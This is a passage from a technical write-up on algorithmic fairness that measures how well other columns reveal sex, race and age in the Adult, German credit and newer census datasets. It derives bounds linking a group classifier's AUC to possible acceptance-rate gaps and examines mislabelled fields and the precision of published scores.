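Researchers usually report the AUC of a group classifier, not the lowest achievable balanced error. But each threshold on the classifier's scores also defines a decision rule, "accept everyone above this score". The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates under that rule is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. In the earlier example of three women and four men, accepting the four highest scorers means accepting all three women and one man, a gap of 0.75.

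Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that AUC minus 1/2 equals the average of these gaps over every share that could be accepted, such as the top 10% or the top 20%, with each share weighted equally. In the example, the average gap is 1/3, which equals the AUC of 5/6 minus 1/2.

The largest gap, $J$, which medical researchers call the *Youden index*, can be much bigger than the average gap. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) gives it as half the total difference between the two groups' score distributions, which is the total variation distance again, now computed from scores. This equality holds if a higher score always means a higher probability of membership.

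An AUC guarantees a minimum value of $J$. If no threshold has a gap above $J$, the ROC curve can never rise above a line that runs parallel to the diagonal and $J$ higher. The part of the unit square above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length $1-J$, so its area is $(1-J)^2/2$. The area under the curve is at most what remains:

$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2}$$

Rearranging,

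$$(1-J)^2 \le 2(1-\text{AUC}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad J \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$$

The geometry was already known. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) quotes a 1999 bound by Shapiro that has the same form but uses an upper limit on $J$ instead of $J$ itself.

| AUC | Average gap over all acceptance shares | Some rule has a gap of at least | No rule has a larger gap than this, if the scores are the best possible |
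|---|---|---|---|
| 0.935 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.794 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.682 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The gap equals the minimum of 0.64 in a file where 64% of the men and 64% of the women have values that reveal their sex and the rest cannot be told apart. The classifier can then err only on pairs in which both the man and the woman are among the other 36%. These are 13% of all pairs, and it ranks half of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.935. With other distributions, the same AUC implies a larger gap. For instance, if the scores of men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, the largest gap is about 0.72.

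The last column of the table is $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$, which is an upper bound on $J$, the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. The ROC curve of the best possible scores is concave, so it lies on or above the two straight lines that join its largest-gap point to the corners (0,0) and (1,1). The area under those lines is $(1+J)/2$, so $\text{AUC} \ge (1+J)/2$ and therefore $J \le 2\,\text{AUC} - 1$.

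Uncertainty in the AUC makes the guaranteed gap uncertain too. An AUC of 0.682 guarantees a gap of 0.20. Ceccon and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.038 for age in German credit, and moving the AUC up or down by that amount changes the guaranteed gap to 0.25 or 0.16.

### Possible and actual gaps

Classifiers predict sex in Adult with an AUC close to 0.935. Some rule based on Adult's features could therefore accept men at a rate at least 64 percentage points higher than the rate for women. The actual gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes is 20 points, less than a third of that.

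A rule that reaches a 64-point gap between men's and women's acceptance rates has to sort people by sex, while an income model sorts them by income, which is only partly related to sex. The gap also depends on how many people a rule accepts. About 25% of the people in Adult earn over $50,000. Men make up two-thirds of the data, so a rule that accepted 25% of everyone, all of them men, would have a gap of only 37 points. To reach 64 points, a rule has to accept at least 43% of everyone.

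A protected attribute can be highly predictable even when decisions show no gap between groups. Suppose a lender's file has one column that identifies sex perfectly and another that records missed payments, which are equally common among men and women. The AUC for predicting sex is 1, so a gap of 100 percentage points in acceptance rates is possible. But if the lender bases its decisions only on missed payments, it accepts men and women at the same rate.

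Whether a trained model ignores a proxy in this way depends on whether the proxy helps predict the outcome. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting*, measured how strongly each feature depends on the recorded outcome in four datasets, including Adult. Features with a stronger dependence tended to have larger disparities between groups, but several features that researchers usually treat as sensitive did not lead to disparate results. They did not measure how well other columns predict the group, so their results concern only the link between group and outcome, which the AUC of a group classifier does not measure.

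Menon and Williamson show mathematically that the accuracy a model must give up to narrow the gap depends on how closely the probability of the outcome follows the probability of belonging to the group. When the two probabilities are unrelated, using the proxies adds little to a model's accuracy, but when they rise and fall together, closing the gap lowers accuracy substantially.

### When the group classifier does badly

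A low AUC from a fitted model is less reassuring than one from the best possible classifier. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), ranking people by the *likelihood ratio* gives an ROC curve that lies above the curve of any other score. This ratio is how common a person's exact combination of features is in one group divided by how common it is in the other. A model fitted to a limited sample only approximates this curve, so its AUC is, apart from sampling error, a lower limit on what the features reveal.

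For any classifier, however crude, some rule has a gap of at least $J$, because thresholding the classifier's scores produces such a rule. But $J$ is the largest possible gap only if no better classifier exists. Feldman and colleagues assume the best classifier when they prove their certificate correct, and Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner with a weak group classifier will underestimate how unfair a buyer could be.

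An invented file with two yes-or-no columns shows how far off a weak classifier can be:

| | Car, lives in a city | Car, no city | No car, city | No car, no city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Half of the men and half of the women in the file own a car, and half of each live in a city, so neither column alone predicts sex. A logistic regression that gives each column one weight has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the weights are. A decision tree that splits on both columns identifies everyone's sex correctly, and a lender with a similar tree could accept all the men and none of the women. An auditor who relied on the logistic regression would certify the file as safe.

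### Why deleting correlated columns may not help

Lenders often look for proxies one column at a time. Sharma cites research by Black and colleagues, who found that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and look for ones highly correlated with a protected attribute. They typically remove the columns they flag. Both columns in the file above have zero correlation with sex, so this review would flag neither.

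Correlation can also miss a single column that fully reveals a protected attribute. If every man works 40 hours a week, and half of the women work 30 and half work 50, men and women have the same average hours and the correlation between hours and sex is zero, but the hours identify each person's sex. Pelegrina and colleagues use a more general measure of dependence partly for this reason. It would detect the link between hours and sex, but would miss the car and city columns if applied to each separately.

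A more common problem is that many weak proxies can combine to reveal sex. Suppose a file has 25 yes-or-no columns, and 60% of men and 40% of women have a "yes" in each, independently of the other columns. The gap between men and women is 20 points in any single column. A classifier that labels everyone with at least 13 "yes" answers a man has a balanced error of 0.154, so a gap of 69 points is possible when the columns are used together. Deleting any ten columns reduces the largest possible gap only to 57 points. If the groups are equally large, each column's correlation with sex is 0.2, so a rule that deletes columns with correlations above 0.3 would remove none of them.

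Sharma, following Weerts and colleagues, distinguishes *simple* proxies, which are single features, from *complex* proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal the group. Sharma's test looks for single features with at least one very revealing value, so it could pass all 25 columns too. Deleting columns lowers the limit on the gap if it removes information that the remaining columns don't duplicate. To check this, an auditor needs to train a new group classifier on all the remaining columns together, using a model flexible enough to pick up combinations.

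## Measurements on the Adult data

Four papers report how well a model can predict sex in Adult, and three of them give an accuracy or the counts needed to calculate one. Those accuracies range from 84% to 88%, in a dataset where 67% of people are men. The published accuracies for race are even higher, but most of that accuracy comes from the base rate, and the highest figure is hard to believe.

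The scores come from Oneto and colleagues, Ceccon and colleagues, and two other papers. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues tested whether the other columns can identify groups that a training algorithm never sees. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) needed substitutes for missing group labels. The last two rows of the table cover the newer census data that Ding and colleagues published to replace Adult.

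| Attribute and data | Source | Year | Model | Columns kept | Measure | Score | Trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, Adult | Oneto and colleagues | 2018 | Random forest | All except sex, race and income | Accuracy | 87.6% | 67% |
| | | | | | F1, women | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| | | | | | F1, men | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sex, Adult | Lahoti and colleagues | 2020 | Linear | Unprotected columns and income | Accuracy | 84% | 67% |
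| Sex, Adult | Kenfack and colleagues | 2023 | Neural network | All except sex and income | Accuracy | 85% | 67% |
| Sex, Adult | Ceccon and colleagues | 2025 | Logistic regression | All except sex and income | AUC | 0.935 ± 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Race, Adult | Oneto and colleagues | 2018 | Random forest | All except sex, race and income | Accuracy | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| | | | | | F1, Black people | 0.71 | 0.18 |
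| Race, Adult | Lahoti and colleagues | 2020 | Linear | Unprotected columns and income | Accuracy | 90% | 85.5% or 90%, depending on the groups |
| Sex, newer census data | Kenfack and colleagues | 2023 | Neural network | All except sex and income | Accuracy | 68% | A little over 50% |
| Race, newer census data | Ceccon and colleagues | 2025 | Logistic regression | All except race and employment | AUC | 0.682 ± 0.011 | 0.50 |

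The F1 baselines are for a classifier that puts everyone in the group in question. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs.

### Sex

Oneto and colleagues print a confusion matrix, and their scores in the table follow from it. Each cell is a share of the whole test set:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled man | 58.2% | 3.8% |
| Labelled woman | 8.7% | 29.4% |

The two correct cells add up to an accuracy of 87.6%. Of the people the forest labels women, 77% (29.4/38.1) are women, and it correctly labels 89% (29.4/33.2) of the women in the file. These give an F1 of 0.82 for women. The same calculation for men gives 0.90.

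The forest correctly identifies 87% of the men, so its error rates for the two groups are nearly equal. This is unusual for a dataset with twice as many men as women, because a model trained only to maximise accuracy tends to classify the larger group more accurately. The likely reason is that Oneto et al. weighted the forest's errors differently for each group during training.

The forest's balanced error rate is 0.12. A lender who accepted everyone the forest labels a man would accept 87% of men and 11% of women, a gap of 76 points (DP = 1 − 2 BER). An AUC of 0.935 guarantees that some rule has a gap of at least 64 points, and this rule is one example.

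The choice of model doesn't seem to matter much. A linear model's accuracy is within four points of a random forest's, and the neural network of Kenfack and colleagues is between them, although they trained it on only 20% of the records, fewer than 10,000 people. Lahoti and colleagues gave their model the income label as an extra input and still had the lowest accuracy of the three. The linear model should have done much worse if sex could be inferred only from complicated combinations of columns, so most of the information seems easy to find.

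### Husbands and wives

Adult's training file has 32,561 rows, which divide by relationship and sex as follows:

| Relationship | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,192 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Other relative | 551 | 430 | 56% |
| Own child | 2,823 | 2,245 | 56% |
| Not in family | 4,430 | 3,875 | 53% |
| Unmarried | 792 | 2,654 | 23% |
| Wife | 2 | 1,566 | 0.1% |
| Total | 21,790 | 10,771 | 67% |

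Husbands and wives make up 14,761 rows, or 45% of the file, and all but three of those rows record husbands as male and wives as female. A rule that accepts only husbands would accept 61% of the men and almost none of the women. This single value therefore gives a gap of 61 points, close to the 64 points that the AUC guarantees.

The same two values also make marital status easy to predict, and Ceccon and colleagues' classifier for it reaches an AUC of 0.989.

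Husbands outnumber wives in the Adult data by more than eight to one, even though every legal marriage in the US in 1994 was between a man and a woman. Barry Becker's filter for people who worked at least some hours can't be the whole explanation, because most married women in the US had jobs by then. His filter on adjusted gross income is a more likely cause, because couples who file taxes jointly have only one such figure between them. If the survey recorded it under the husband, the filter would have dropped most wives, whether or not they worked.

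### What the other columns add

A single column can serve as a classifier. Each person's score is the share of men among everyone with the same value, so every husband scores 0.9999 and every wife 0.001. Counting pairs of one man and one woman in the training file then gives an AUC for the column:

| Columns used | AUC for sex |
|---|---|
| Relationship | 0.87 |
| Marital status | 0.76 |
| Occupation | 0.75 |
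| All columns, logistic regression | 0.935 |

The first three figures use the same rows for fitting and scoring. This would normally be a mistake, but it makes very little difference here because each column has at most 15 values and there are over 32,000 rows.

Relationship alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.87, so it ranks 13% of man-woman pairs wrongly, counting ties as half. Adding all the other columns halves this to 6.5%. Relationship already identifies the sex of husbands and wives, so most of the improvement must come from the 17,800 people who are neither. Men make up 48% of this group, and guessing the more common sex for each relationship value is right for only 59% of it.

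The published scores show how much better the full models do on these people. If a model classifies every husband and wife correctly, it needs about 73% accuracy on the others to reach the 85% overall accuracy that Kenfack and colleagues achieved. Similarly, if the logistic regression ranks all husbands above all women and all wives below all men, an overall AUC of 0.935 requires an AUC of about 0.81 among everyone else. If it makes mistakes on the spouses, it has to do even better on the rest.

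Occupation probably accounts for much of this. Men hold 95% of the craft and repair jobs in the training file and 94% of the transport jobs, while women hold 67% of the clerical jobs and 95% of the jobs in private households. So Adult would contain fairly strong proxies for sex even without its data on marriage.

Sharma proposes a test for single columns that fits the "husband" case well. It flags a column if, at any of its values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches a threshold

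$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's base rate. $B$ is how many times more common the value must be among members of the group than among everyone else, and the auditor chooses it. A threshold of 95% for a group that makes up half of a dataset corresponds to $B = 19$. With the same $B$, the threshold is 90% for women in Adult and 97% for men.

Relationship fails this test because 99.9% of the wives are women, and occupation fails because of the 149 people who work in private households. Marital status passes, since its most revealing values are "widowed", with 83% women, and "married to a civilian spouse", with 89% men. Yet by AUC, marital status is a slightly stronger proxy for sex than occupation, because a column can be informative about nearly everyone even if no single value makes a person's sex almost certain.

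### Removing the relationship column

In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) delete the relationship column from Adult because "husband" and "wife" are "near-perfect predictors" of sex. They also delete the survey weight and the numeric copy of the education column.

They then train a logistic regression to predict sex and plot its accuracy and F1 as they vary the share of men in the training or test data. They call its performance on individuals unsatisfactory and say it can become worse than random. These are harsh tests, in which the share of men ranges from almost none to almost all, so they don't show how well the classifier does on an ordinary random split. Fabris et al. also report that the protected attribute seemed harder to infer in their other two datasets, where they predicted the race of criminal defendants in Florida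 and the sex of credit card customers in Taiwan. Adult therefore still seems comparatively easy without the column that reveals the most about sex.

The counts in the training file suggest the same thing. If relationship is removed but marital status stays, a model can still identify who is married, and 89% of the people married to a civilian spouse are men. Labelling all of them men would misclassify roughly 1,650 women. This would lower accuracy by about 5 points but raise the balanced error rate by more than 7, because those women are 15% of all the women in the file. There could be further losses among the unmarried, since the relationship value "unmarried" also carries information about sex.

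Marital status alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.76, so the best classifier without the relationship column must do at least that well. It should do better, because occupation is also strongly linked to sex. Ceccon and colleagues deleted Adult's columns one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with sex, until a classifier predicted sex no better than chance.

### Race

Adult has few obvious proxies for race. It has no surnames or addresses. Native country helps predict race for some groups, and the survey weight may help a little, because the Census Bureau sets the weights partly to match population totals by race, age and sex.

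It is therefore surprising that the random forest of Oneto and colleagues does so well. The table below shows the full confusion matrix, again in percent of the test set, with the true groups in the columns. The last two rows compare each column's total with the base rate from the same paper.

| Predicted | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | American Indian or Eskimo | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
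| White | 78.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Black | 4.6 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Other | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Column total | 85.5 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Base rate | 85.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The forest predicts race with 90.4% accuracy, only 5 points better than labelling everyone White, but accuracy understates its performance. It correctly labels 81% of the Black people in the test set, and 62% of those it labels Black are Black, for an F1 of 0.71. Its average recall over the five groups is 0.82, compared with 0.20 for guessing without the data.

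The columns for Asians and American Indians don't match the base rates, and their labels appear to be swapped. Even with the labels swapped back, each total is off by a few tenths of a point. The possible swap doesn't affect the overall accuracy or the scores for Black people.

The implausibly good results for the smallest groups are a bigger problem. "Other" is a leftover category with about 100 people in the test set, yet the forest correctly classifies 88% of them from columns like education, occupation and working hours. It also correctly classifies 93% of a group that is either American Indians or, if the names are swapped, Asians. Native country could help identify Asians born abroad, but not those born in the US.

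The same paper's results for COMPAS, the criminal records from Florida, give more reason for doubt. The forest assigns 87% of defendants to the correct one of six racial groups, while Lahoti and colleagues report an accuracy of 61% for race on COMPAS and Kenfack and colleagues report 72%. The comparison is rough because these papers use different versions of the data, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 15 to 26 points. The labels in the COMPAS matrix for sex also seem to be swapped, since the column for men adds up to 19% and the file is 81% male.

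A random forest can score almost perfectly on rows it was trained on, so an overlap between the training and test rows would produce numbers like these. Oneto et al. say they computed the matrices on the test set, and nothing in the paper shows that the sets overlapped. Still, it would be unwise to rely on their race figures until someone reproduces them. Their accuracy for sex in Adult is less suspect because it is only about 3 points above the 84% and 85% in the other two papers, but those two figures are safer to quote.

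The 90% accuracy that Lahoti et al. report for predicting race may be no better than always guessing "White". Their plots of Adult divide people into White and Black, who make up 85.5% and 9.6% of the dataset. If their classifier only had to tell these two groups apart, always guessing "White" would be right about 90% of the time. If it had to separate White people from everyone else, that guess would be right 85.5% of the time, and the classifier would have learned something. Lahoti et al. take the 90% as evidence that race in Adult correlates strongly with the other columns. An accuracy this close to the base rate can't establish that, but an AUC would have shown whether it was true.

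The most usable result for race comes from a different dataset. Ceccon and colleagues drew a 1% sample of the employment records in the newer census data and predicted whether a person was White. The AUC was only 0.682, even though the inputs included citizenship, whether the person was born in the US, and relationship. If Adult is similar, race is much harder to infer from it than sex. But the forest's labels in the matrix above, reduced to White and non-White, would alone give an AUC of 0.87. Differences between the two datasets may explain some of the gap between these AUCs, but probably not most of it.

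### The newer census data

Ding and colleagues built their replacement for Adult from the American Community Survey, a much larger survey also run by the Census Bureau. Kenfack and colleagues applied the same method they had used on Adult to the replacement's 2018 income data, which has ten features and covers 1.6 million people. They predicted sex with 68% accuracy, compared with 85% on Adult.

Part of the drop comes from the base rate. Men are a little over half of US workers, so a trivial classifier that always predicts "male" gets just over 50% on the newer data, compared with 67% on Adult. The network's gains over this baseline are almost equal, at roughly 16 points on the newer data and 18 on Adult. But a point is harder to gain when fewer errors are left. The network eliminates more than half of the trivial classifier's errors on Adult and about a third on the newer data.

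When two groups are about the same size, the overall error rate is close to the balanced error rate, which here is about 0.32. Accepting everyone the network labels a man would therefore produce a gap of about 36 percentage points between men's and women's acceptance rates. On Adult, the forest's labels produced a gap of 76 points.

In the survey's 2018 codebook, the relationship column, an obvious candidate for revealing sex, uses a single code for "husband/wife". It therefore shows that someone is married to the head of the household, but not which spouse is the man.

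Merging the husband and wife codes doesn't fully explain the drop. If Adult had a single code for both, the relationship column's AUC would fall only from 0.87 to 0.77, because 89% of the spouses in the file would still be men. Adult has so few wives that being married is itself a proxy for being male. A survey with similar numbers of working husbands and wives doesn't have this problem.

The 68% figure is also a lower limit on what can be inferred from the newer data. The survey's occupation column has several hundred codes, compared with 14 in Adult, and many of these detailed occupations are heavily male or female. A model that treats each occupation as its own category could do considerably better than one that receives the code as a single number, which will miss most of this pattern.

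Kenfack and colleagues also measured how uncertain the predictions were. For a predicted probability $p$, they use the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0 for a prediction made with certainty and 0.69 for a coin toss. The average was 0.15 on Adult and 0.42 on the newer data, so the network was much less sure of people's sex in the newer data. It was also too sure of itself on Adult. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, its error rate can't exceed the average entropy divided by $2\ln 2$, which for Adult is 0.15/1.39, or 11%. The actual error rate was 15%. On the newer data the limit is 30% and the error rate 32%, which is nearly consistent. Anyone who selects only the "certain" predictions on Adult should therefore expect more mistakes among them than the probabilities suggest.

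### Is Adult typical?

Sex appears to be unusually easy to predict from ordinary columns in Adult. For law school admission records, by comparison, Lahoti and colleagues report an accuracy of 58% for sex, and Kenfack and colleagues report 55%. Ceccon and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.998, but from chest X-rays rather than ordinary columns.

A researcher who tests a fairness method only on Adult is therefore testing it where sex is unusually easy to infer. A method that relies on predicted sex may work there and fail on the newer census data, where about a third of the predictions are wrong. An auditor also can't assume that Adult's 0.935 applies to a bank's file. The figure could be far lower if the file has no column that nearly determines a person's sex, or higher if it includes first names or titles such as "Mrs".

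## Measurements on the German credit data

German credit is the lending dataset that fairness researchers use most, and its columns are closer to what a bank knows about its customers than census columns are. A simple model can predict from them whether a borrower is over 25 with an AUC of about 0.79. The data can't provide a similar figure for sex, because the field that researchers usually read as sex doesn't record it.

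### What the "sex" field contains

Each borrower has one code that combines sex and marital status. The code table in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's original release gives the wrong meanings for three of the four codes in use. Ulrike Grömping published the correct meanings in 2019 and donated a corrected release to the repository. The counts below come from the shares in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*.

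| Code | Borrowers | Original table | Corrected table | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | 50 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated | Male |
| A92 | 310 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man | Female |
| A93 | 548 | Single man | Man, married or widowed | Male |
| A94 | 92 | Man, married or widowed | Single woman | Male |

The original table also has a fifth code, for single women, but none of the 1,000 borrowers has it, which might have been a reason to suspect the data.

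The usual sex label, which follows the original table, gives 690 men and 310 women. However, 92 of the "men" are single women, the only borrowers whom the codes identify as women with certainty. The 310 "women" include an unknown number of single men. The true number of women could therefore be anywhere from 92 to 402, and the usual label is right for between 60% and 91% of borrowers. These limits are approximate because the corrected table doesn't list widows under any of the codes for women. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected release, sex "cannot be recovered" from the field.

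A classifier trained on the usual label learns this pattern:

| | Single | Not single |
|---|---|---|
| Women | "Male" | "Female" |
| Men | "Female" | "Male" |

It predicts whether the borrower is either a woman or single, but not both. The invented file with car and city columns had the same structure. A logistic regression could do badly even if the loan records revealed both sex and marital status quite well, because evidence that a borrower is a woman makes the label "female" more likely for married people and "male" more likely for single people.

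Excluding the 310 ambiguous borrowers leaves only women who are single and men who have been married, so any column linked to marriage would seem to predict sex.

The label also distorts comparisons of credit risk. If it is read in the usual way, 72.3% of men and 64.8% of women are good risks. But in the records, 67 of the 92 single women (73%) are good risks, as are 432 of the 598 men who are or were married (72%). The 64.8% is the rate for the mixed group, which includes both men and women, so the 7.5-point gap doesn't measure a difference between the sexes.

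The error affects a result in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), which combines the 31% share of "women" with Germany's 1994 population to calculate a lower bound of 0.42 on a woman's chance of being selected into the data. With the range of 92 to 402 women, the same formula gives a bound from 0.10 to 0.63. The year is also wrong, because the repository received the file in 1994 and the loans are about twenty years older.

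### Predicting the "sex" label

Cornacchia and colleagues tested a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They held out 100 borrowers for testing, in the same proportions of groups and outcomes as the whole file. By the usual labels, 69 of them were "male" and 31 were "female".

Cornacchia et al. chose the settings with the best F1 to avoid unbalanced predictions, but whether this helps depends on which sex is treated as the positive class. Labelling everyone male gives an F1 of 0.82 if men are the positive class and zero if women are.

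Even an AUC near 0.5 on this label would be weak evidence about whether loan records reveal sex. A classifier that identified every borrower's sex correctly would have an AUC against the usual label of 0.93 if all 310 people with code A92 were women, 0.68 if half were, and 0.50 if 41 were. Nobody knows which of these counts is closest to the truth. Any other AUC or F1 for sex on these labels has the same problem, however good the method.

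Cornacchia is also one of the authors of the 2025 paper by Ceccon and colleagues, which uses age instead of sex for German credit.

### Age

The file records age as a number, so the errors in the code table don't affect it. Ceccon and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate the 810 borrowers over 25 from the 190 who are 25 or younger. The AUC averaged 0.794 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.038, compared with 0.935 for sex in Adult. An AUC of 0.794 means that some rule based on the same columns could accept older borrowers at a rate at least 36 percentage points higher than younger ones. That minimum is 30 points if the AUC is one standard deviation lower and 42 if it is one higher.

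The cut-off makes the task harder than separating young borrowers from old ones. The age distribution in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes 369 borrowers under 30, so 179 people in the "older" group are 26 to 29. A 25-year-old's loan application probably looks much like a 26-year-old's. If the classifier did no better than chance at separating the young group from the 26-to-29-year-olds, it would need an AUC of about 0.88 for separating the young group from borrowers aged 30 or more to reach 0.794 overall.

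The columns that reveal age are probably those that record things people accumulate over time, such as length of employment. About a quarter of borrowers had been with their employer for at least seven years, which a 25-year-old could have done only by starting at 18 or earlier. If no young borrower had, this value alone would cover 31% of the older group and give an AUC of 0.66. Some Germans did start apprenticeships at 15 or 16, so the real AUC is probably lower. Marital status, property and the number of past loans at the bank could also help predict age.

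Housing is another likely proxy, but the original code table is wrong about that column too. It lists 713 borrowers as home owners, 179 as tenants and 108 as living rent-free. In the corrected table, the 713 are tenants, the 179 live rent-free and the 108 own their homes. The mistake doesn't change the AUC, because the three groups are the same whatever they are called, but it can distort explanations of the classifier's predictions. The original table would label a young person living rent-free with parents as a tenant, so someone inspecting the classifier's weights could conclude that renting is a sign of youth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* therefore advises against using the original release to study how models can be explained.

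The age comparison also depends on which group includes the roughly 40 people aged exactly 25. If they are counted as young, the young group's rate of good risks is 0.795 times the older group's, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. Valentim and colleagues count them as older, and the ratio in their training sample of 700 is 0.821, which passes. Part of the difference could come from the sampling, but whether the data passes a legal rule of thumb shouldn't depend on how researchers group 25-year-olds.

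### How precise the scores are

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC, meaning how much it would typically vary between random test samples. For an AUC of $A$ and a test set with $n_1$ positives and $n_2$ negatives,

$$\text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_2-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_2}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

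$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and $Q_2$ the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Both terms are needed because pairs that share a person are not independent. A test set with 31 positives and 69 negatives has 2,139 positive-negative pairs but only 100 people.

With $A = 0.70$, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. The numerator is then 0.21 + 30 × 0.048 + 68 × 0.086, or about 7.54. Dividing by 2,139 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.059.

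The table gives the result for this case and two others, with the smaller group as the positive class. The last column is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Prediction | Test set | AUC | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual "sex" label | 31 and 69 | 0.70 | 0.059 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Age | 19 and 81 | 0.794 | 0.065 | 0.67 to 0.92 |
| Age, if every borrower is tested | 190 and 810 | 0.794 | 0.020 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

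The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.065 for age, higher than the 0.038 that Ceccon and colleagues observed, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is rough. If the runs were independent and their results followed a bell curve, 0.038 would be compatible with a true value from 0.026 to 0.070. The formula's approximations also treat the two age groups differently, so it gives 0.049 if the older group counts as positive.

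By the same formula, a classifier that predicted the "sex" label no better than chance (a true AUC of 0.50) would score between 0.38 and 0.62 on about 95% of such test sets.

Comparing two methods on the same test set is more precise, because both are scored on the same easy and hard cases. Even so, suppose both have an AUC near 0.70 on a test set of 31 "women" and 69 "men", and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.059 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.038, so a difference of less than about 7 points could well be chance. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take roughly 600 test records, leaving 400 for training.

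*Cross-validation* gets around this by splitting the file into, say, ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Every borrower is then tested once. The ten results are not independent, though, because the training sets overlap. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, correct for this by dividing the counts in the combined confusion matrix by

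$$1 + (K-1)\rho$$

where $K$ is the number of parts and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. A common approximation is $\rho = 1/K$. With ten parts the divisor is 1.9, so the 1,000 borrowers in German credit are worth about 526 independent ones. If the same discount applies to an AUC, the standard error for age rises from 0.020 to 0.028.

Barrainkua and colleagues also repeated ten-fold cross-validation on German credit 10,000 times, dividing the borrowers differently each time. They used age as the protected attribute and compared several methods for making classifiers fairer. The results varied with the division, and the equal opportunity gap was less stable than accuracy.

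This is unsurprising because the gap depends on so few people. A test set of 100 has about 19 young borrowers, of whom 11 are good risks. Changing the decision for one of those 11 moves their acceptance rate by 9 percentage points. Ceccon and colleagues found an equal opportunity gap for age of 0.07 on German credit, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a single run could easily show the model favouring the young.

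### What the file can show about lending

Even without the age column, one German bank's records from the 1970s contained enough information about age for a simple model to rank about 79% of pairs correctly. Modern lenders often have much more data on each customer, but this dataset doesn't show how much of that data would reveal age, and the effect could differ between countries.

The outcomes are harder to interpret, because "bad" covers borrowers who were anything from late to in default, while "good" means they paid every instalment on time. The dataset leaves out rejected applicants, so nobody can use it to measure whether the bank turned away young people unfairly. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that it is better suited to decisions made after a bank clerk has screened the applicants. The listed loan amounts are the output of an unknown formula that preserves only the order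 of the real amounts.

The extra bad loans in the sample exaggerate the gap between age groups. The file has 110 good and 80 bad risks among the young, and 590 good and 220 bad among the rest. If only 5% of the bank's loans had gone bad, scaling the bad loans down to that share would give good-risk rates of 91.8% for the young and 95.6% for the others. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 4, and the ratio of the two rates would rise to 0.96, well within the four-fifths rule. The 5% figure is only an illustration because the bank's true rate is unknown, but any rate well below 30% would have a similar effect.

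Researchers can still use the file to check that a new method runs. The "sex" label is harder to defend, yet researchers have kept using it since it was corrected. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as the protected attribute, and advises fairness researchers not to use it. Le Quy and colleagues split the field into separate sex and marital status columns in their survey of datasets. In fairml's *German Credit Data*, the copy that comes with a fairness package for R, gender is already a separate column, so a user may never see the combined codes.

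*First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a paper on trade-offs between fairness and performance, still extracts gender from the field, seven years after the correction. Its credit model, a small neural network, was 98% accurate on the training data but 72% accurate on the test data, and approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The network had mostly memorised its training examples. The fairness analysis then used its probabilities to compare two groups that do not correspond to men and women.

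## Experiments that change how much the features reveal

How well the columns predict a protected attribute sets only an upper limit on how unequal a model's decisions can be. To study how predictability affects actual decisions, Ceccon and colleagues added a known prejudice to the training data of several models. They compared data where the attribute is easy to predict with data where it is hard to predict, then deleted proxies to see whether that reduced the prejudice's effect.

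### Adding prejudice to the labels

They used eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Six involve tabular data, and the main results for these come from logistic regression. The other two involve medical images, for which they trained neural networks. No model received the protected attribute as an input.

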